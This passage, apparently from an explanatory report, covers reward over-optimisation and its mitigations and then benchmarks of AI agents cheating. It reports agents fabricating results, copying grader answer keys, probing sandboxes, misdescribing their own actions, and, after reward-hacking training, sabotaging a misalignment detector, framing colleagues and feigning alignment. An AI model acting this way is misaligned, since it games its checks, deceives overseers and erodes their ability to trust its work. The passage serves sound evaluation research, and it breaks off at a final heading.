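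Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough for it, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are capable enough. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

### How later work changes the picture

Some training methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, although a parabola in d had a similar error. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

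Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a model in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The logarithm appears because choosing an answer is like taking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

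This suggests allowing a divergence of about ln(pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical prompt and M is the number of comparisons. A lower limit gives up some of the improvement that the data could support, and a higher one may let the policy over-optimise the proxy. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support about 6.9 nats and a million support about 9.2. In this example, ten times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 15 percent. But p is a simplification whose value nobody can look up, so the rule is better for deciding how much to raise an existing limit than for setting the first one.

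Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The square root of ln M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score when the labels were accurate, and about 95 percent when a third were randomly reversed. With the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. These tests also used an AI model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

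### Sudden drops in true reward

Gao and colleagues' curves bend gradually, which would let a developer see the peak coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the decline can be abrupt. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped sharply at some size. Pan and colleagues call these sharp drops phase transitions.

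In one traffic task, some self-driving cars have to merge onto a busy motorway. The true objective includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the merging cars before they reached the motorway. To see why stopping scores well, suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops, its passengers never arrive, but the other cars continue at 30 and the average is 28.5.

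The COVID proxy counted public health and the economy but ignored political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions before clear signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but might have provoked unrest. In the insulin task, the proxy was medical risk and the true objective was a poor patient's total expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

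Other measures of capability besides network size also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward, and in traffic control, finer control over acceleration lowered it. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would rarely have given a warning, because the correlation was positive in every case but the merging task described above. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly gives a small mathematical example in which RLHF makes acceptable answers less common even though the reward looked predictive in training.

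These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and started from language models that already wrote sensible answers. Pan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks through reinforcement learning, so a larger network could find strategies that a smaller one never did. A developer moving to a more capable model should therefore measure the peak again.

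### Stopping early

To stop at the right time, a developer needs a measure that training doesn't use, such as new human comparisons or a slow inspection by experts. The developer checks it at intervals, ends training when it stops improving, and keeps the version of the policy that scored best. The measure must not share the proxy's flaws, as the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o trial did. Choosing the best of many versions also optimises the held-out measure to some extent, so a final check should use a different measure.

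If no such measure exists, the developer can use a cautious rule instead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested one that prevented any fall in true reward in every experiment. But the rule often stopped optimisation well before true reward peaked, and lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

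A KL penalty limits optimisation throughout training. The policy maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a policy the developer trusts, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward ÷ λ). A high λ keeps the policy close to π₀, and a low one lets it pursue the reward.

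Suppose that π₀ uses a trick to fool the grader once in 1,000 answers, and that the trick scores 5 points more than an ordinary answer. The trained policy uses the trick 1.2 percent of the time with λ at 2, 13 percent with λ at 1, and 96 percent with λ at 0.5. The developer would normally try several values of λ and compare them on a held-out measure. A λ that suppresses the trick also suppresses any brilliant answer that is equally rare and scores equally well.

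Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a lower divergence, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose that π₀ gives a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 percent of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 100, but its KL divergence from π₀ is only 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy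 become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so future rewards may have them.

Limiting changes in the policy's actions may also fail to limit their consequences. A car that steers one degree to the left at every moment behaves almost like a normal car, but it eventually leaves the road. Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, detectors that used the average difference rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one only 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

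*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises a policy for spending time in different states from the trusted one. It measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ² ÷ μ₀ − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new and trusted policies spend on each combination of state and action. Dividing by μ₀ makes it very expensive to do something that the trusted policy almost never does. In the example of the worthless answer, the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

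A simplified version of the argument shows why this protects the true objective. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation under the trusted policy. If the new policy raises the proxy by G, the true reward must change by at least

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².

The first part is the gain that the correlation predicts, and the second is the most that the part of the true reward not explained by the proxy can fall. With ρ at 0.8, G at 1 and χ² at 1.21, the true reward rises by at least 0.14. If the policy gets the same G by visiting rarer states, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.4 and the policy could do harm.

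In practice nobody can list every state, so *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network to estimate the divergence by telling the two policies' behaviour apart. In tests that included Pan and colleagues' environments, penalising the states visited gave a higher true reward than penalising actions every time. The chi-squared version often did better than a KL penalty on the same states and was less sensitive to the value of λ. The method requires an extra network and keeps the agent closer to familiar situations, so an agent whose best strategy leads somewhere the trusted policy never goes will probably not find it.

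### Choosing at random from the top tenth

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, quantilisation. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system told to make money on the stock market does not consider whether it causes a crash. A maximiser picks the plan expected to make the most money. A quantiliser starts with the plans a trusted policy might choose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top share, q. In the formal definition given in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each option in the top share keeps its relative probability under the trusted policy.

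Suppose the trusted policy is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 trading plans, and only the plan with the highest expected profit would cause a crash. Profits follow a bell curve, and the table gives the average profit in standard deviations above the mean.

| Share chosen from, q | Number of plans | Average profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 1.75 | 1% |
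| 1% | 10 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Best plan only | 1 | 3.2 | 100% |

Choosing from the top 10 percent brings more than half of the maximiser's extra profit with a hundredth of its risk. In general, a quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy to take any particular action. If the trusted policy would cause a disaster once in a million tasks and the developer will accept one in 10,000, q should be at least 1 percent.

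Quantilising requires a trusted policy whose risks the developer can estimate, which is difficult when disasters are rare. The limit on how much more likely an action can become also applies only to each random choice. An agent that picks each of 100 steps from the top tenth could make a particular sequence of steps 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy, so it has to quantilise over whole plans. A quantiliser will also rarely choose a good plan that the trusted policy would almost never produce. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can make any answer at most n times as likely.

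### Discounting uncertain rewards

Developers can also optimise the reward less strongly where they have reason to doubt it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the reward each action will bring, and records how much human raters disagree about it. The more the networks or the raters disagree, the less that reward counts.

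Suppose the agent scores each action by dividing the average estimate by 1 plus the standard deviation. If three networks value a familiar action at 8, 8 and 8, its score is 8. If they value a strange one at 2, 10 and 18, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 8, so its score is about 1.1, and the agent chooses the familiar action. The developer has to decide how heavily to discount each kind of disagreement. Discounting too heavily would make the agent avoid anything new, including improvements.

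Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents, with competitive performance when the reward was correct. This is early evidence, since the 93.6 percent figure comes from small grid worlds and the human raters were simulated. The method also assumes that the networks disagree more when the error in the reward is larger. This assumption fails if all the networks ignore an omitted attribute, such as the vase. Aouad and colleagues cite 2023 work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

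### How much constraint is enough

All of these methods leave the developer to choose a number, such as λ, q or the time to stop. Marklund and colleagues, whose other theorems concern the danger of optimising a fixed proxy without limit, also prove that a suitable number exists. They call the result Goldilocks' Law. In it, the agent maximises

λ × average proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P is its distribution over policies, and P₀ picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Here λ multiplies the reward instead of the penalty, so a higher λ means more optimisation pressure.

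They prove in Theorem 3 that, for any amount of information about the true objective above zero bits, some proxy containing no more than that amount, combined with some λ above 0, gives a better average result than the uninformed policies do. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

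The reason is easiest to see when λ is close to 0. The gain is then approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy and true rewards across the policies in P₀, so even a weak positive relationship produces a gain. But the gain can be tiny. If two policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks the better one first 51 percent of the time, choosing at random gives 0.5 on average and following the proxy gives at most 0.502.

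The designer can't use the theorem to choose λ or to check whether their existing proxy is one that works. To find λ, they need an independent measure of the true result, as they do for early stopping. Marklund and colleagues add that constraining a system also limits the value it can produce.

Whether competition lets developers accept that limit depends on how much performance they give up and who notices the damage. Near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, a developer loses little by stopping early. In the example where a = 1.2, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence still achieves 91 percent of the largest gain. A cautious rule that gives up 44 percent of the gain would be much harder to justify to investors.

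Companies have less reason to limit optimisation when buyers compare products by their proxy scores. A company that chooses from 147 answers would look worse than a rival that chooses from 22,000, even though its product would be better. If over-optimisation harms customers themselves and they notice quickly, as they did with GPT-4o, a company has a commercial reason to stop earlier. It has much less reason if the harm falls on other people, like the passengers stuck beside the motorway, or takes years to appear.

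A limit that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but someone would have to define it. Setting the same cap on KL divergence for every developer wouldn't work. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, and note that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially.

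## Testing whether the system pursues the task or the measure

A developer who stops training early enough still has to find out what the system learned. A coding agent that passes every test may be good at fixing programs or at finding the answers to the tests. Its score can be the same in both cases, so researchers have designed several kinds of evaluation to distinguish them.

| Test design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
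|---|---|---|
| A second measure that training didn't use | Work that passes the usual check but fails a different one | Correct answers that the agent copied |
| A task that only cheating can pass | Cheating when honest work fails | How the agent behaves when honest work would succeed |
| A planted shortcut | Use of that shortcut | Shortcuts nobody planted |
| An environment without the answer | Attempts to find the answer | Answers the agent remembers from training |
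| Reading transcripts | How the agent got its result, including methods nobody expected | Anything the record leaves out or the reader overlooks |

### Grading the work a second time

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 AI models tasks such as searching server logs and building small prediction models. The agents could often see some of the checks on their work. A hidden grader outside their reach then recalculated the right results.

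One task asked for a prediction model and a report on its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read the visible checker's code and found that it tested only for three numbers in the report and a file with the right name. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. This passed every visible check, but the hidden grader exposed it.

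A hidden grader can't expose an agent that copies the right answer. In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes an honest agent about eight steps. It came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, so the run counted as a success, and only the record of the files o3 had opened revealed the copying. The copied answers would serve someone who just wanted the entries, but a developer needs to know how o3 would do on a log that comes without an answer file, and the run provides little evidence of that.

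### Tasks that only cheating can pass

ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, uses tests that conflict with the written instructions. For example, if the instructions require a function to return 4 but the test checks for 5, an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the test. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents break the instructions. Thaman argues that this measures whether a model can fabricate a result, not whether it tends to do so when it has an honest alternative.

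An agent that breaks its instructions isn't always being dishonest. It might conclude that the test is wrong, correct it and tell the user, as a good colleague would. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that inconsistent tests can lead to such disclosed repairs, so a researcher also has to check what the agent told the user.

Phan and colleagues found a similar problem in a chess test by Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs. The agent played against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and could secretly ask another chess engine for moves. The prompt said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players", and ran 20 games with each prompt against an equally strong opponent.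 The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra used the other engine fell from 90 to 15 percent, and for Claude Fable 5.1 from 30 percent to zero. An impossible order may leave it unclear whether outside help is part of the test, so an agent's behaviour under such an order is weak evidence of what it would do under a sensible one.

Impossible tasks also need a secure environment. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a task that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had accidentally made unsolvable. One model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

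### Shortcuts that the agent could ignore

Thaman's tasks can all be solved without shortcuts. He followed the common practice of leaving grading files where the agent can read them, but did not deliberately add weaknesses. Each model attempted 40 tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts, while o3 took them in 11.8 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent.

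DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. It took shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of cases. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The smallest figures deserve some caution because Thaman gives V3 a rate of 0.4 percent in one family, which the stated sample doesn't explain. Ten tasks of six steps make 60 observations per family, so a single exploit would be 1.7 percent.

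Exploits became much more common once a chain reached five tasks. The fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman also tried a stricter environment, which restricted access to files, verified each step and protected the grader. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

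CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, deliberately includes shortcuts in its tasks. In one task, an agent in a geography tournament has to work out a photograph's location from what it shows. The image file's metadata mentions another file that contains coordinates. The agent has cheated if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the mention of the file. The prompt doesn't forbid reading them because Phan and colleagues rely on common sense about what a tournament is for, just as an interviewer relies on it instead of listing every way a candidate could cheat.

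The table gives some of their results for nine agents, as of late September 2026. Each figure except the overall score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The overall score averages ten categories, including one for sycophancy that measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards what the user hopes or believes.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
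|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 34 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

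Some press reports give other figures because they describe an earlier set of results. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (22 September 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as lowest at 48.2 percent and Grok 4.6 as highest at 81.5 percent. The later results include Claude Opus 5.5, replace Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 in the main comparison, and put Astra at 47.4 percent.

In several categories, honest work can't succeed, but the agent can't easily tell. The checker for protein designs accepts only six planted sequences, the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and a drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. Phan and colleagues wanted success to look possible so that agents wouldn't treat the task as broken. These categories measure what an agent does after honest work keeps failing, and the rates would probably be lower if good work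 sometimes passed.

In the protein task, after the checker had rejected seven designs, Claude Opus 5 found a file of designs that a colleague had submitted. According to a summary of its reasoning, it decided not to look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities. In its next action, it opened the file. Opus 5 evidently knew enough to recognise this as cheating, so a clearer explanation of the task might not have prevented it.

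Phan and colleagues warn that a low score is not evidence that an agent doesn't cheat, "only that it did not take the opportunities we planted". Claude Opus 5.5, for example, opened planted proofs in 62 percent of the mathematical tasks but never cheated in four of the categories scored by behaviour besides software engineering. It would have looked almost perfectly honest on a benchmark without mathematics.

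### Taking the answer away

An agent may look for an answer to copy even when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested this with 20 programming tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Developers often build a training task by copying a project and restoring it to its state just before someone fixed a fault. If they do this carelessly, the fix remains in the project's history, which is stored in a system called Git. Gui removed all later history, blocked the network and let the agents read files but not change them.

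Eight models attempted each task three times, for a total of 480 runs, and nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. Gui sorts the attempts by how far they go beyond normal engineering. At the lowest level, an agent looks for later versions of the project. At the next level, it searches Git's internal storage for deleted material. At the highest level, it searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in.

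In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the fault and tried to download their code. When that failed, it tried again to confirm that the network was blocked, looked for later versions in the project's history, and finally worked out a fix from the code. Someone who saw only the final answer would have thought the run was honest.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, made no attempts that he counts as cheating. It looked through installed packages in one task, but that task was about a program that wouldn't build, so checking the packages was part of the work.

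That exception shows how hard it is to classify a command. Listing the source code installed on a computer is classified at the most serious level, but an engineer might do it for ordinary reasons, so some of the recorded attempts may be innocent. Gui also gives no overall rate and combines each model's three runs on each task, so a model that searched once looks the same as one that searched every time. Because there was nothing to find, nobody can tell how many attempts would have succeeded elsewhere.

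Gui believes the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but he didn't train any models, so he couldn't test it in this study.

Researchers can also compare an agent's scores with and without access to the answer. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which one leading model had looked up most of its successful fixes instead of working them out. Its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

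### Reading what the agent did

A transcript records an agent's commands, the results and any reasoning it wrote down. Reading transcripts can uncover methods that no test designer planted or foresaw, even in runs recorded for another purpose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming graders.

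AISI applied the method to cyber-security tasks in July 2026, using an AI monitor and human review. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for five models, with 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. These are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

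Cheating can account for much of a benchmark score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cyber-security tasks under three prompts and audited the 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Two earlier audits reported much lower rates of cheating, 0.3 percent of logs in one and 3.4 percent of successful runs in the other. The three audits examined different runs and didn't all use the same denominator, so the difference doesn't show that cheating has increased.

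An agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of them. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented forbidden actions as permitted. Their written reasoning helped only somewhat, since some models wrote very little before acting. In Thaman's study, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit explanation, usually that the shortcut was more efficient, so a monitor that looked only for such explanations would have missed the other 28 percent.

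### Why the same model looks honest on one benchmark and not on another

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a set of public evaluations called the Frontier Hazard Tracker at the start of December 2026. The company says it funds them independently, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the evaluation for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the GPT-6 Astra in CheatBench. Three models appear in both CheatBench and the tracker, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives their tracker rates.

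| Agent | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than Gemini and Grok on both tests, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. But the rates differ between the tests, and so does the order of Gemini and Grok.

**Task difficulty.** An agent has little reason to cheat when honest work is easy. Thaman made his tasks harder, raising the typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23, but kept the same shortcuts. All 13 models then took shortcuts more often, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. In Gui's study, at least one of the eight models searched for the answer on every task except correcting an email address and adding a label for an image format.

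**Whether the prompt forbids the shortcut.** Phan and colleagues added to their prompts either a reminder to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, addressed to the agent, or the reminder "Don't cheat!" The table gives average scores across the ten categories. The board games category includes only chess here, so the starting scores can differ slightly from the overall scores above.

| Agent | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work | No reminder |
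|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.8 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 46.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.9 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

GPT-6 Astra would rank as the most honest of these four on a benchmark with a reminder, and third on one without. Without the reminder, it may have been unclear to Astra that the shortcuts were off limits, in which case a developer can largely solve the problem with better instructions. Or the reminder may have worked because it implied that somebody would check. Phan and colleagues left explicit bans out of most of their prompts partly for this reason, and partly because real users never list every dishonest way to do a job.

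Bans can also shift cheating to other methods. In the Dreadnode audit, increasingly strict prompts cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under some prompts. Agents also turned from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, says that instructions sometimes work well but can have unintended results if worded imprecisely.

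**What counts as cheating.** Gui treats a fix that a model remembers from training as honest work, because the model knew it before the run began. Compagna (2026), in *Recall Not Reasoning*, counts the same behaviour as cheating in tests of coding agents on security faults. Both choices are reasonable, because remembering a fix breaks no rule but shows little about whether the agent could repair a new fault. Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking is wider and includes crossing a boundary. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. CheatBench counts only a few specific acts in each task, so it might not have recorded the deletion.

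**Awareness of being tested.** An agent that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so the test would understate how often it cheats. CheatBench doesn't show this pattern. Agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the runs in which they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3 percent of the rest. But finding the bait gives an agent more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. An agent may also suspect a test without saying so. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that it was in a benchmark and used this to look for the fix. It reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a whole project and revert it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be in the project's history, and it searched there.

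How often a model cheats can depend on its harness, the program around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of CheatBench tasks, excluding sycophancy, when it ran in the harness from its maker, Meta, and in 96.6 percent when it ran in a general-purpose harness. The difference was much smaller for other models. A developer who connects a model to different tools therefore can't assume that published scores still apply.

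A model may also score well because it isn't capable enough to find the shortcut. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models. They also used fewer of the clues they found, so ability doesn't fully explain the difference. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating among the five models it tested, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

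### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times, reads every transcript and finds no cheating. If the agent cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs, p is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have been unlikely. A quick approximation of p is 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of runs.

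| Runs without cheating | 95% upper bound | Cases this allows in 100,000 similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A developer who has only the 300 clean runs can't rule out about 1,000 cases in 100,000 deployed runs, though the real number could be zero. Many of CheatBench's categories have only about 20 tasks, so even a score of zero in one of them is weak evidence against rare cheating.

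The calculation makes the upper bound too low because it treats the runs as independent, and test runs rarely are. The 300 runs might consist of 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and an agent that does a task honestly once will probably do it honestly again. If all 15 attempts at a task always turned out alike, the developer would have only 20 independent results, and the upper bound would be 14 percent. When the attempts are only partly correlated, a common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. If m is 15 and ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearly 8 percent.

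The bound also assumes that the developer noticed all the cheating. If the monitor catches only half of all cases, the bound for 300 independent runs doubles to about 2 percent. When cheating is rare, it's hard to show that a monitor catches much more than half. Thaman checked 50 of the runs that his automatic rules had passed as clean and found no missed exploits. By the same formula, this is compatible with exploits in nearly 6 percent of such runs, a higher rate than he measured for eight of his 13 models.

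Finally, the deployed runs have to resemble the tests. Users bring harder tasks and different tools, and their computers contain shortcuts that no tester thought of. In Thaman's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the ordinary tasks, with a 95 percent interval extending to 1.3 percent, but it took shortcuts in 1.8 percent of cases on the harder versions. Shortcut-taking may also cluster, since thousands of users with the same software could expose an agent to the same flaw in the same week.

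## Repairing a training signal that has been exploited

When tests show that a model has learned to cheat, its developer has to repair the training signal before training goes much further, because each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely. There is also some evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded, so even a trick that only fools a unit test may affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

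### How hacking can spread to other behaviour

The best-known experiment on this is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The environments were vulnerable to those hacks, so the experiment tests what happens after a model starts hacking, not how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

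The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic says nobody trained or instructed the model to deceive. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to much broader misbehaviour.

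Other groups have found the hacking easier to reproduce than its spread into wider misbehaviour. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was uneven. One of the most misaligned models invented a compliance violation to frame a colleague in 65 percent of the tests that gave it the chance. But it disrupted a monitoring system in 4 percent of tests, and gave misaligned answers to 2.5 and 5.5 percent of the questions in two general sets. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised the three available hacks, and so learned less about seeking reward in general.

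Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about the available hacks. By the end of training, the runs that learned to hack did so nearly every time. Misalignment rose as these runs began to hack, with no such rise in runs that never learned to.

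*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a more severe result. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that had either let a model hack its reward in an earlier run or proved hackable on review. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to succeed at a task. In simulations where another language model supplied the results of its actions, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. It also gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

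The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cyber-security simulations. This is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change. But Anthropic chose those environments because they were hackable, so the result doesn't show how many hackable environments an ordinary training run could contain before the model misbehaved in the same way.

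OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Closing a loophole stops a model that has only memorised that exploit, but a reward-seeker may look for another loophole.

According to METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. If so, their behavior resembles reward-seeking. Some researchers have instead described the break-in as an attempt to get the answer key. It happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't by itself show what in training led to it.

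### Fixing or removing the environment

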